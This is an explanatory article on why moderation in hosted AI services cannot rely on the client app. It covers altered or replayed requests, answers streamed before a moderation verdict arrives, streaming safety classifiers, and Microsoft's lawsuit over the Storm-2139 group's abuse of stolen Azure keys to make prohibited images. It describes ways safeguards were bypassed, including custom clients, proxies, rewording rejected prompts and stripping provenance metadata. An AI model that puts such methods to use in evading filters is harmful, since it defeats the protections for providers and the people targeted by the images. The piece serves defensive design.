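# Client-side trust in hosted AI services: modified and replayed requests, and moderation on the server

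## What does a hosted AI service receive, and who controls it?

A hosted AI service is a model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, that runs on its provider's computers and that people use over the internet. The software that sends messages to the service is the client, which can be a web page, a phone app, or a program that a developer has written. The computers that receive these messages are the server, whether they belong to the model's provider or to the developer of an app built on the model. Each message from client to server is a request. Along with what the user typed, a request contains settings, credentials that identify the account, and often the earlier conversation.

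The client runs on a device that the user controls, so the user can alter the client or replace it with another program. The server has little information beyond the request itself. Client-side trust is the assumption, often unstated, that the request came from unmodified software that worked as intended. Moderation, meaning the checks that block, alter or report prohibited inputs and outputs, apart from the model's own refusals, can depend heavily on that assumption. If some of those checks run in the client, a user can remove them.

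### One image request, there and back

The model is only one part of a hosted AI service. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, lists the user interface, programming interfaces (APIs), databases and the modules that process input and output as parts of a system built on a large language model (LLM). An ordinary request passes through most of these parts.

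Suppose a user opens a greeting-card app built on OpenAI's models and asks for a picture of a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf (OpenAI's own stock example). The page puts the sentence in a request with the image size, the earlier turns of the conversation and a credential from the user's login. It may first run its own check, such as comparing the sentence with a list of banned words.

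The request goes to the app developer's server. That server confirms the login, adds the developer's instructions and sends a new request to OpenAI's service with the developer's credentials. Some companies put a gateway here, a server between the client and the model provider that forwards requests and may apply its own rules. Someone who uses ChatGPT directly skips this stage because OpenAI runs both the application and the model.

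The model must also receive the earlier conversation with each new prompt, because it has no lasting memory of it. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most chat services the provider imitates memory by adding the past exchanges to each new prompt. A stateless API keeps no record between requests, so the client resends the conversation each time. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* offers both arrangements for editing a picture over several turns. The developer can refer to a stored response by its identifier or send the earlier image results back in full. The sender controls the record of what the model produced only in the second case.

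The input filter comes next. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a September 2026 account of one image model's safeguards, a language model judges whether a request violates policy, and OpenAI refuses a violating request before it reaches the image model.

To produce an image, the main language model writes a tool call, a structured instruction to other software, in this case the image generator. (Whether a user could supply a tool call that the model never wrote is a separate question.) The model also rewrites the prompt. In the sample that accompanies OpenAI's *Image generation*, the reference page for the tool, the one-line request for the cat and the otter becomes a fuller description in which both animals are "cute and friendly" and the style is heartwarming. The image model thus works from text that did not exist when the request left the user's device, so no filter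 in the page could have examined it. OpenAI has a second check at this stage, in which a monitoring model inspects all the text and images that go into the image tool.

The image model then generates the picture, and the same monitor checks it before the user sees it. If the picture passes, it goes through the developer's server to the page. If a check fails, the developer's server gets an error instead. The error may give the stage of the block and a broad category such as violence, but OpenAI does not share the classifier's scores.

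| Stage | Whose computer | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Client, outbound | The user's | Everything: text, settings, any history it sends, login credentials, and whether the client's own checks run |
| Application server or gateway | The developer's | Only the contents of the incoming request |
| Input filter | The provider's | The words and images under inspection, not the inspection |
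| Main model and image tool | The provider's | Influence through wording, no direct control |
| Output filter | The provider's | Nothing directly |
| Client, on return | The user's | Everything, including any blur or warning laid over the picture |

The last row is easy to forget. A page that receives a prohibited picture and hides it has already delivered the picture.

### What encryption does and does not protect

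Almost all of this traffic runs over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. Because of this encryption, Ryu and colleagues rate attacks on the traffic between browser and service as very hard to carry out. But they also point out that whoever controls the browser can potentially control all the data that goes through it.

Encryption protects a request as it travels between the user's device and the server. But the client assembles the request before encrypting it, on a device where the user can run any software. A valid encrypted connection and a valid login show that someone holding the credentials sent the request and that nobody changed it on the way. They don't show which program composed the request, or whether that program ran the checks its designer included.

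### The entry in the weakness catalogue

Security engineers have known about this mistake since at least 2007, when "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security" became entry 602 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring software and hardware flaws run by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue held 956 weaknesses when version 5.0 was released on 28 October 2026, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). That version slightly revised the definition of entry 602. In substance, a product now has this weakness if its server relies on the client to run a safeguard meant to protect the server, according to *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a copy of the entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

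Under that definition, whether a control in the client counts as client-side enforcement depends on its purpose. A blur over a gory picture, for viewers who would rather not look, can safely sit in the client because a user who removes it gives up only a personal convenience. A block on pictures that the provider will not supply to anyone protects the provider and third parties, so putting it in the client is client-side enforcement.

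MITRE's *CWE-602* illustrates the flaw with a small program for changing a customer's address. The client sends a name and password to the server for verification, and sends the new address only if they are correct. The server then changes the address without checking that the login succeeded, so a client without the login step can change anyone's address. The password check runs on the server, but it is worthless because the server relies on the client to act on the result. An AI service would have the same flaw if it relied on code in the page to get a verdict from a moderation server and then determine whether to call the model.

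In a second example from the entry, an online shop's page restricted the use of a coupon, but the server did not limit the number of requests for the same coupon. Replay means resending all or part of a request that the server has already accepted. A client designed to send something only once offers no protection against replay.

MITRE's main remedy is to repeat on the server every security check that the client performs, because a user can change the values after the client has checked them or remove the checks altogether. In both cases the server receives the altered values. The client's checks are still worth keeping because they tell an honest user immediately what is wrong with an input and save the server a little work. They can also help detect attacks. If the server receives an input that the real client would have stopped, that is a sign that something else sent it.

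This remedy is complete for the banned-word list in the greeting-card page, because the server has the same sentence and can run the same comparison. But the server cannot tell from a request alone whether a person approved an action, or whether the model gave a certain answer ten minutes ago. To check such claims, it needs its own record or some proof attached to the data. In its second piece of advice, which covers these cases in general terms, MITRE recommends that designers add integrity checks and strong authentication where a server must place some trust in what it receives, and manage them in one central place so that no path through the code misses them.

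### End users and developers

"User" can mean the end user, who is making a greeting card, or the developer, who built the app, has an account with OpenAI and pays for the requests. The two have different rights. The developer's server is a client of OpenAI, which controls it no more than the developer controls the end user's phone. The reasoning behind CWE-602 therefore applies both between the phone and the developer's server and between that server and OpenAI.

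The developer may legitimately do things that the end user may not. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers can pick the model, force the image tool to run or let the main model determine whether it runs, and choose between standard and less restrictive image filtering. OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images under its content policy at both levels. A developer who chooses the less restrictive level is using an option OpenAI offers, so this does not bypass the filtering.

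The same setting can be proper or a breach, depending on who put it in the request. If the developer's server fixes the level of filtering, the end user cannot change it. If the page sends the level and the developer's server forwards it without checking, any end user who can alter the page can choose the level in the developer's place. In either case, OpenAI's server would receive an ordinary request from an authenticated customer using a documented option.

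OpenAI also recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a stable identifier for each end user, made by hashing a username or email address (turning it into a code that does not show the original). Without one, requests from all of a developer's end users may appear to come from the developer. An identifier that the developer's server derives from the login is harder for an end user to change than one that the page supplies.

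Someone who opens a developer account and writes a program for private use is the developer, the end user and the owner of the device. There is no application server between that person and the provider, so the provider's checks are the only ones outside that person's control.

### Jailbreaking, prompt injection and tampering by others

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model produces what it would normally refuse. The request arrives in the normal way and every filter runs, but the wording still works. When someone alters the client instead, the request may be plainly worded, but the check that would have caught it never runs. OpenAI's tests of its image safeguards give a rough sense of the two problems. The company ran prompts written to elicit prohibited pictures against the complete system. For the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a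 safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a prohibited picture that a user would have seen. The 1.09% is the failure rate when the filters ran. The 21.9% is roughly the share that depended on the filters running, and for sexual content that share was 89.1%. These prompts were deliberately hard, so neither figure applies to everyday traffic, and some of the blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures. Still, better training of the model would mainly help with the 1.09%, while moving a filter from the client to the server would help only with the 21.9%.

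Prompt injection here means hostile text in material the model reads, such as a web page it has been asked to summarise. The model may mistake that text for an instruction. The user is then typically the victim, and the client may be working as its designer intended. Moia and colleagues note that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, treats jailbreaking as the direct form of prompt injection and planted text as the indirect form.

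In the most closely related case, a third party tampers with someone else's client. Schwarz describes how a malicious browser extension, desktop program or repackaged phone app could add text to a user's request before it leaves the device. In the paper's example, someone asks how beer is brewed, and the server receives the question with extra instructions attached. Because the request is well formed and the login is genuine, the server cannot distinguish the added text from what the user typed. Schwarz calls this discussion conceptual and does not test the attack. Ryu and colleagues tested tampering of this general kind on people using ChatGPT to write code, and 17 of 21 participants failed to notice the security holes it introduced. The study was small, but it suggests that victims cannot be relied on to spot the problem themselves.

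A server may be unable to distinguish a request altered by a thief from one altered by the account holder. The two cases need different remedies because the user's interests differ. One of Schwarz's proposals is that the server show the user the full request, including any added text, and ask for confirmation before it enters any privileged mode. This would help a victim, but a user who added the text on purpose would confirm the request.

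## Why does a check in the browser or app not protect the service?

A check in the browser or app does not protect the provider from a user who controls the client. If the client examines what the user has typed before sending it, the user can skip or get around that check. A client can also hide an answer after receiving it, but by then the answer is already on the user's device.

### Checks before sending

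In the greeting-card app, the page compares the user's sentence with a list of banned words before sending it. The simplest way to bypass this check is to use a client that skips it. The developer's server then receives a request that looks the same as one that passed, because passing the check adds nothing to the request. The page could add a note to each sentence that passes, but an altered client could add the same note. In early ChatGPT, the web page reportedly triggered some of the moderation checks.

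A check can also run correctly on content that changes before the client sends it, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Moving the check to a moderation server does not solve this if the client still forwards the text to the model's server, because nothing ensures that both servers receive the same text. Even without tampering, an honest user's request can contain unchecked material if the app attaches a document or the earlier conversation after the check.

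To close this gap, the developer could have the moderation server issue a pass for each approved sentence, which the page must attach to the image request. A pass that isn't tied to a particular sentence can be used with any request. Even a pass that is tied to one can be replayed with that sentence later, under another account or in another conversation. "Make it look more realistic" is harmless after a request for a cartoon otter, but may not be after a request for a picture of a real person. Checking for alterations won't catch this, because every part of a replayed request is genuine. The server needs a record of what it accepted before and in what setting.

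In each case the server receives content that its designers assumed something else had checked. MITRE warns that such input may enter the application as trusted data, so the rest of the program may handle it less carefully than it would handle an unfiltered message.

### How much a client filter appears to add

When a service has one filter in the client and another on the server, the client filter looks more useful than it is. For example, a hypothetical client filter might catch 95% of prohibited requests, and an independent server filter 80%.

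| | Normal app | Altered client |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests that users try to send | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stopped in the client | 9,500 | 0 |
| Reach the server | 500 | 10,000 |
| Stopped on the server | 400 | 8,000 |
| Get through | 100 (1%) | 2,000 (20%) |

If the client filter catches a share *c* and the server filter catches a share *s*, the share that gets through is (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*) in the normal app and 1 − *s* from an altered client. The second share is 1/(1 − *c*) times the first, or 20 times here, however good the server filter is.

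Improving the client filter widens the gap between the normal app and an altered client. If the filter caught 99%, only 0.2% would get through the normal app, but an altered client would still get 20% through. Raising the server filter's catch rate from 80% to 90% would halve both figures.

The formula for the normal app assumes that the two filters make mistakes independently, so that the server filter catches 80% of what the client filter misses. Real filters may miss the same requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop jailbreaks of its Claude models. Two classifiers built from language models tended to agree more about which attempts were suspicious than one such classifier and a probe did. A probe is a small detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity. Combining the two similar classifiers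 brought only modest gains. So if a company builds similar client and server filters, the figure for the normal app is probably above 1%, and could be as high as 5% if the server filter misses everything that the client filter misses. The figure for an altered client would still be 20%, because the server filter is then the only one working.

MITRE's main remedy is to repeat the client's check on the server, which is the extreme case of two similar filters. An exact copy catches nothing new from the normal app, but it means that removing the check from the client no longer helps an attacker. With the 95% filter on both sides, 5% of the requests it should block get through, whether they come from the normal app or an altered client.

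Testers who use the official app will therefore overstate the protection. They find that 1% of prohibited requests get through and may report that moderation stops 99%, but the server filter, which users can't remove, stops 80%. The server's logs also make prohibited requests look rare, because only 500 of the 10,000 attempts made in the normal app reach the server. Those 500 are the ones the client filter missed, so they may be a poor guide to how the server filter handles the rest. A fair test has to run the full set of prohibited requests against the server filter alone.

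A few altered clients can substantially raise the share of prohibited requests that get through. If they sent a tenth of all prohibited requests, 2.9% of the total would get through, and about 69% of those would come from altered clients.

Even the 20% may be optimistic, because it assumes that people who alter a client write the same kinds of requests as everyone else, when they are presumably more persistent. *Exstill* (2026), a report by a chip designer that also reviews how AI companies screen traffic, cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to each defence bypassed twelve recent ones, most of them in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The attacks did not involve an altered client, but they give some idea of how far *s* can fall when someone is trying to lower it.

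### Answers that arrive before the verdict

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes it. This complicates output moderation, because a moderator that needs the complete answer must either hold the text back until the answer is finished, which makes the user wait, or let the text appear and check it afterwards. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the period in which unchecked text may be on display an exposure window.

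Azure OpenAI, through which companies use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers, offers a version of each. By default, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service collects the answer in a buffer and sends it to the user in chunks, releasing each chunk only if it passes the filters. With the alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, the service sends each token immediately while the filters run alongside. If they find a violation, the service stops the stream and sends an error, which Microsoft guarantees will come within about 1,000 characters (perhaps 170 English words) of the offending text.

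In Microsoft's sample of a blocked answer, the prompt asks for the lyrics of a famous song, and the model starts to supply them. By the time the copyright filter ends the stream, the service has already sent the roughly 990 characters that the filter's notice refers to.

Microsoft's documentation recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It recommends the asynchronous option for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants, provided that the developer can remove text from the display afterwards. It also warns that material flagged late may fall outside Microsoft's copyright commitment to its customers. Microsoft (2023) at first offered the asynchronous option only to customers whose applications it had approved, because some harmful text could get through. Customers can now turn it on themselves in their filter settings. Amazon's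 cloud business, AWS, gives developers the same choice and also makes the buffered mode the default, according to *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026).

In both services, the output normally goes first to the developer's server, which the end user does not control. A developer could hold Azure's unfiltered stream on that server until the verdict arrives and then pass it on. Nothing would leak to the end user, but most of the speed gained would be lost. Text can leak when the server forwards each token straight to the page and relies on the page to remove it later.

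| Design | What the user's device has before the verdict | Delay for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer, then release it | Nothing | The time to write the whole answer |
| Check and release in chunks | Nothing from the current chunk | The time to fill and check a chunk |
| Check each token, then release it | Nothing from the current token | A short pause per token |
| Release at once, check alongside | In Azure's case, up to about 1,000 characters | None |
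| Release the whole answer, then check it | Everything | None |

### Withdrawn answers in practice

Several well-known chatbots have shown users an answer and then deleted it. In February 2023, Microsoft's newly launched Bing chatbot gave the Associated Press a toxic answer, erased it within seconds and moved on to a fun fact about a breakfast cereal mascot, according to the agency's report on NBC DFW. That month, Bing also wrote to Kevin Roose of the New York Times about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, before a safety filter appeared to replace the message with a generic error, according to a passage from Roose's column quoted by Townhall. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes Microsoft's later Copilot explaining a slang word for buttocks, stopping mid-sentence, deleting the whole answer and suggesting another topic.

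The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek drew attention for the same behaviour in January 2025, this time over political subjects. Fortune (2025) found that both the web page and the app started writing about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and then replaced the text with an apology. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked which famous picture shows a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. The answer gave the picture's name and date before it vanished, so the user had received everything the question asked for. The German broadcaster DW saw DeepSeek finish an answer about Taiwan's status and delete it seconds later.

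These press tests covered only a handful of prompts, so they don't show how often answers were withdrawn. The on-screen behavior also doesn't show whether the server or the page's own code triggered the deletion. Either way, Roose, PetaPixel, DW and 404 Media all reported what the deleted answers contained, which is fairly direct evidence that deletion did not take the information back.

To display a sentence, the page must have it in readable form on the user's device. If the moderation verdict arrives after the server has sent the text, the server can only send an instruction to remove it. A modified page can ignore that instruction, and even an unmodified page may remove the text only after the user has read it or photographed the screen.

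If the server stops the stream, no change to the client can reveal the text it hasn't yet sent. A late verdict on a long answer can therefore still prevent most of the harm if the harmful part is spread over many paragraphs, but it does much less if the harmful part fits into one line, such as somebody's home address. The server can also drop the withdrawn answer from its record of the conversation, so that the model doesn't build on it in the next turn.

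### Why designers accept the exposure

Speed is the main reason. NVIDIA's moderation toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, checks a streamed answer in chunks of 200 tokens by default, according to *Exstill*. If a model writes 50 tokens a second (an illustrative rate), the user sees nothing for four seconds. Most of that delay comes from waiting for the chunk to fill, because the check itself is fast. *Exstill* measured about 27 milliseconds for a short verdict from a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the size of a small guard model, on a current NVIDIA chip. After the first chunk, the text arrives in bursts, but the answer finishes barely later than it would without moderation.

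Smaller chunks would shorten the wait. With chunks of 10 tokens, the first words would appear after a fifth of a second, but the service would need 20 times as many checks, each with less context. OpenAI writes in its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderation model that reasons through a written policy, that such reasoning is hard to scale across all of a platform's content because it takes time and computing power. For its internal version, the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that needs closer review. In some circumstances it runs the reasoning model asynchronously, which keeps the service fast and still lets the company intervene later. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that in some launches OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of total computing to safety reasoning.

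Developers who rent a model face the same pressure. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, addresses complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. It passes on a fix from users, which is to switch the output filter from the default to the asynchronous mode. A developer who does this to speed up a page also changes when moderation happens, perhaps without giving that change much thought.

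### Classifiers that judge text as it streams

If a classifier could reliably judge an unfinished answer within a few milliseconds, a service could check every token before releasing it and would mostly not have to choose between speed and safety. Researchers have done a good deal of work on such classifiers in 2025 and 2026.

A moderator trained to judge complete answers tends to flag too many harmless ones when it sees only part of the text. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete answers and then applied it to answers as they were being generated. It wrongly flagged about 37% of the harmless answers, compared with about 7% when it saw them whole. The researchers then built a monitor of the same size for unfinished text, using 29,000 prompts and answers with labels for individual words. This monitor wrongly flagged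 only about 2% of harmless answers. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

The operator sets how many harmful tokens the monitor must count before it stops an answer. Stopping at the first harmful token catches about 99% of harmful answers, but about 16% of the answers it stops are harmless. Raising the threshold to about ten tokens lowers that share to around 2% but lets about 9% of harmful answers through. The providers of a children's app and a customer-service bot would reasonably choose different thresholds.

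*SentGuard* (2026) describes the options for how often such a classifier can run. Checking at every token allows the earliest intervention, but it needs one classifier call per token and often judges half-formed phrases. Checking the whole answer gives the classifier full context, but it can't stop anything before the end. The paper's own system checks at the end of each sentence. Alibaba's open model Qwen3Guard checks every token. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the user's prompt goes to the chatbot and the guard at the same time. The guard then labels each new token as safe, unsafe or controversial, and the surrounding software is responsible for interrupting the answer.

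StreamGuard, a system by Kavumba and colleagues, estimates how harmful an answer is likely to become. They argue that checking whether a partial answer is already unsafe is too late, because the unsafe words are already there. For a prompt *x* and the first *t* tokens of an answer, the target is the expected value of a safety judge's score, between 0 and 1, over plausible ways of finishing the answer. Nobody can compute that exactly, so the researchers had four language models each write four continuations of a partial answer, had a judge score all 16, and trained the classifier on the average. An opening such as "The" gets a low score because most answers that begin with it are fine, but an opening that nearly always leads to harmful content gets a high score before any of that content appears.

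The largest version intervened on time for 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers, late for 2.5% and never for 4.9%. The figures for the comparable Qwen3Guard model were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. Both models raised false alarms on roughly 4.5% of a set of harmless but alarming-looking answers. "On time" means no later than the end of the first sentence marked as unsafe in the test set. If a service releases text immediately, the user could read that whole sentence and the system would still count as on time.

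*Run One, Get Two* (2026) measured the delay more finely on the same 813 answers. With its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, its detector caught 83.6% of the answers, with a median delay of 5 tokens after the unsafe part began. Qwen3Guard caught 84.7%, with a median delay of 7. With only 1% false alarms allowed, the delays were about 8 tokens for the paper's detector and about 17 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard missed about twice as many of the same answers here as in the StreamGuard test. These percentages therefore depend heavily on where the researchers set the threshold and should not be compared across papers.

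A median delay of 5 or 17 tokens is much shorter than Azure's 1,000 characters. If the server always held back the newest 20 tokens, the user of a 50-token-a-second model would be 0.4 seconds behind, and in at least half of the detected cases the verdict would come before the unsafe part had left the server. The remaining cases could take much longer. The server could instead wait for a verdict on every token. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier designed to work that way, with only 16 million trainable parameters to keep the pause per token short. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the guards they tested, which is less than even a small model takes to produce its next token.

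The large providers have moved in this direction too, and the extra computing required has fallen. Anthropic's first such system added about 23% to the computing needed and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In the newer version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe scores every exchange while the model is writing and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran this version on a month of real traffic from December 2025 without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design that ran one large classifier on everything, and Anthropic estimates that it adds around 1% to the computing needed. Paid testers found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts to break it. Google DeepMind has put probes for cyberattack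 misuse into production, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a probe backed by a larger model made fewer errors than the larger model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Probes read the model's internal activity, which exists only on the computers that run the model. A provider therefore could not move a probe into the user's browser, and the user has no copy to remove. *Exstill* points out that a developer who builds on another company's model and sees only its text cannot use probes either. That developer needs a text classifier, like StreamGuard, or has to rely on the provider's.

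So latency was a better excuse for showing unchecked text in 2023 than it is now. These classifiers still miss some text they should catch, and even a fast one on the server protects nobody if the service releases the text before the check finishes. But a provider that runs its filters asynchronously in 2026 mostly saves a fraction of a second and some computing, which doesn't seem worth the risk of releasing text it would refuse to supply to anyone.

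### What client checks are still good for

Client checks are still worth keeping because they give honest users quick feedback. Most people who type something prohibited into a greeting-card app aren't trying to get around its checks. They may not know the rule, or may have pasted in more than they meant to, and an early warning spares them a violation on their account. In the hypothetical example, the client filter stops 9,500 of 10,000 prohibited requests from the normal app. If most of those were accidents, the filter catches thousands of honest mistakes immediately. Hiding a withdrawn answer is similarly useful because it spares an unsuspecting reader the rest of a nasty paragraph.

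A filter in the client should probably be simple. Users can inspect whatever the page contains, so if it included a copy of the provider's main classifier, they could test wordings as often as they liked without the server seeing the attempts.

When the server repeats the client's check, a hit suggests tampering, but the cause may be innocent. The user may have an old version of the app with a shorter word list, the checking script may have failed to load, or the app may have attached a document after the check ran. A single hit is worth logging, and a steady run of them from one account is worth investigating. This only works if the server's check is identical to the client's. A block by a different server filter is weak evidence of tampering, because that filter is there to catch what the client's check misses even when it runs normally. In the example, it stops 400 requests from people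 using the normal app.

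## What did the Azure image-generation case show?

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a client built from scratch, rather than an altered copy of an app's own page as in the greeting-card example. It alleged that they had used this client and stolen customer credentials to make prohibited pictures with OpenAI's image model DALL·E on the Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. The fullest public account is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 27 February 2025, which names four of the defendants. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, and no reported ruling has decided whether these allegations are true.

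### The alleged scheme

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was making prohibited images with customers' API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer's account. In a May 2025 account of the investigation, Microsoft says it revoked one stolen key and then saw more appear on an anonymous message board. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In the complaint, Microsoft did not claim to know how the group had obtained all of them, but in the May account it attributes the thefts to customers who had left their keys exposed on a public platform.

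Microsoft alleges that the group built two pieces of software. The client was a web application with a simple form for requesting pictures, which let people use stolen keys without writing code. The other ran on a reverse proxy, a server between the client and Azure. It altered the traffic and forwarded requests that the group had disguised as a legitimate customer's. When a picture came back, the proxy saved a copy to a computer in Virginia, logged the prompt and sent the picture to the user. Technically, this is much like what a company's gateway does, except that these users had no right to the accounts.

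The scheme allegedly produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft says the activity ran from at least July to September 2024, though the complaint alleges that some communications in the scheme continued until at least January 2025.

| Person | Where Microsoft places them | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Iran | Controlled the website and code repositories for the client |
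| Ricky Yuen | Hong Kong | Kept a version of the proxy for Google's cloud, with apparently stolen Google keys |
| Alan Krysiak | United Kingdom | Had stolen credentials and a version of the proxy for Azure and other companies' AI services |
| Phát Phùng Tấn | Vietnam | Had stolen credentials and a similar version of the proxy |
| Unnamed | Illinois | Had access to the proxy software |
| Unnamed | Austria | Had links to a website in the group's infrastructure |
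| Four unnamed users | Not given | Made prohibited images with the tools |
| Three unnamed users | Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark | Got into the service unlawfully but apparently made nothing prohibited |

Microsoft dropped its claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed, but kept the right to sue again. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published on the day of the amended complaint, divides the group into creators of the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them (often with several tiers of service and payment), and users. It also reproduces an anonymous tip that one proxy had more than 3,500 users, which would make the seven users in the complaint a tiny sample. The number may be unreliable, because the tip came while suspected members were emailing Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another.

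### Prompt transformation

By default, Azure rewrote every image description before DALL·E made the picture, a step Microsoft calls prompt transformation. OpenAI's own image tool does much the same. The step was meant to guard against risks such as pictures of public figures, deceptive images of political candidates and protected material. Azure's reply included the revised description and the picture's address.

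A filter can only accept or reject a prompt, but a rewriting step can change it, for example by replacing a named politician with an unnamed person in a suit. The customer still gets a picture, and it may be harmless even if the filter would have missed the problem in the original prompt.

This step ran on Microsoft's computers, but Microsoft alleges that the group designed its client to try to prevent it. The complaint does not explain how, and at least two kinds of weakness would fit the allegation.

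If the server let anyone with a key turn rewriting off, it was trusting the client with a safeguard, which would be the flaw in MITRE's entry 602. The server should ignore such a setting, or honour it only for customers the provider has approved. But if the client added wording that got the rewriting model to leave the prompt alone, this was closer to a jailbreak that the software carried out for the user. Ignoring settings would not prevent that, and the provider would need a rewriting model more resistant to such wording, or a check on its output.

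The complaint also gives no success rate. Microsoft alleges that the client was designed to "try to prevent" rewriting, but does not estimate how many of the images depended on this.

Microsoft's second allegation about request settings is easier to classify. The company alleges that its system should have delivered a customer's output only to a destination the customer had specified, but that the client and proxy effectively let users change the destination. If so, the sender could control a value that Microsoft meant to be fixed. A server can guard against that by comparing the value with its own record of the customer's choice. This weakness affected who received the pictures, but would not by itself have let a prohibited prompt through the filter.

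### What a rejection tells an attacker

According to Microsoft, the client told users when Azure had rejected a prompt under its content policy. The proxy logged the filter's results when no picture came back. Microsoft alleges that these features, together with the attempt to block rewriting and the ability to send requests programmatically, let the group find ways around the company's safeguards. Microsoft's investigators describe users reworking blocked prompts and sharing the techniques that worked.

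If the greeting-card app gets no picture, its developer needs to know whether the service is broken or the customer asked for something prohibited. Azure therefore returned an error when it rejected a prompt, and marked the response when it had filtered some of the output. An attacker can also learn a little from each of these messages about what the filter blocks.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a prompt will get past the filter. Suppose each reworded prompt has a chance *p* of getting through, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a hypothetical *p* of 2%, that is about 64% after 50 attempts and 87% after 100. Someone who learns from each rejection should do better than this. Once one person finds a wording that works, the rest of the group can use it until the provider blocks it.

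Hiding the rejection message or making it vaguer would probably help only a little. Attackers would no longer learn which stage blocked the request or why, so their next attempt would be less informed, but they could still tell that the request had failed because no picture arrived.

Limits on repeated violations seem more useful. Azure's abuse monitoring already considered how often, and how severely, a customer's prompts broke the rules. Stolen keys make such monitoring harder because they let one person spread attempts over many accounts. For example, 300 rejected prompts sent with 30 customers' keys come to only ten per customer. After confirming abuse, Microsoft normally emailed the customer and usually gave them a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the key was stolen, the email may alert the customer to the theft, but suspending the account would punish the victim.

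### What kept working

Azure still moderated requests from an unofficial client. Its classifiers examined prompts and outputs on Microsoft's own computers, and according to the complaint, they still rejected prompts. The client's feature for reporting rejections would have had little purpose otherwise. Based on the facts Microsoft has published, the filter was running but missed the prohibited images.

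Azure also kept marking the pictures with Content Credentials, metadata in the image file that records where a picture came from. The copies the proxy saved carried this mark, and Microsoft credits it with helping investigators trace many of the images they found. Microsoft alleges that the group's system could also remove the metadata and replace it with its own. A server can mark every picture it sends, but it can't stop the recipient from removing the mark, so provenance data is useful for tracing careless users and much less useful against someone who knows it is there.

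Revoking keys also worked. Microsoft claims that the group would have kept using the stolen credentials beyond September 2024 if the company had not invalidated and replaced them. Microsoft expected the group to resume if it obtained more keys, which is plausible because replacing one customer's key doesn't stop the group from using another that is exposed publicly.

Microsoft has since reported that it dealt with the rewording methods, strengthened its safeguards and helped the affected customers improve their security. Its May 2025 account does not mention changing prompt transformation or how request settings are handled. Microsoft may simply not want to publish that much detail about its defences, but there is no public explanation of a fix for the part of the case most relevant to client trust.

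### Why this is only partly a case about client trust

Microsoft expected customers of its API to write their own programs, so there was no single official client for the group to replace. A paying customer could have built a similar form for requesting pictures without bypassing anything. The complaint does not describe any content filter that ran in a client and disappeared when the group used its own.

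The group got in with stolen keys, so other people paid for the pictures and the requests appeared under other people's names. Three users apparently made no prohibited content, which suggests that these benefits mattered even to people with no interest in it. Better checks on request settings would not have addressed the theft, because the service would still have received valid keys.

A stolen key can also give the thief its owner's permissions. Azure let customers adjust their filters, but gave full control over filtering only to customers it had approved. A thief with an approved customer's key could presumably use the weaker filtering Microsoft had granted that customer, even if the server trusted no settings in the request. Microsoft does not allege that this happened here.

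The service may have failed to rewrite some prompts or send some output to the right place because it trusted the settings in users' requests. Even if Microsoft had fixed both problems, users could still have reworded their prompts until some got past the filter. Seeing which prompts were rejected made this easier, but the underlying weakness was that the filter accepted some descriptions of prohibited pictures. A jailbreak typed into Microsoft's own website would exploit the same weakness.

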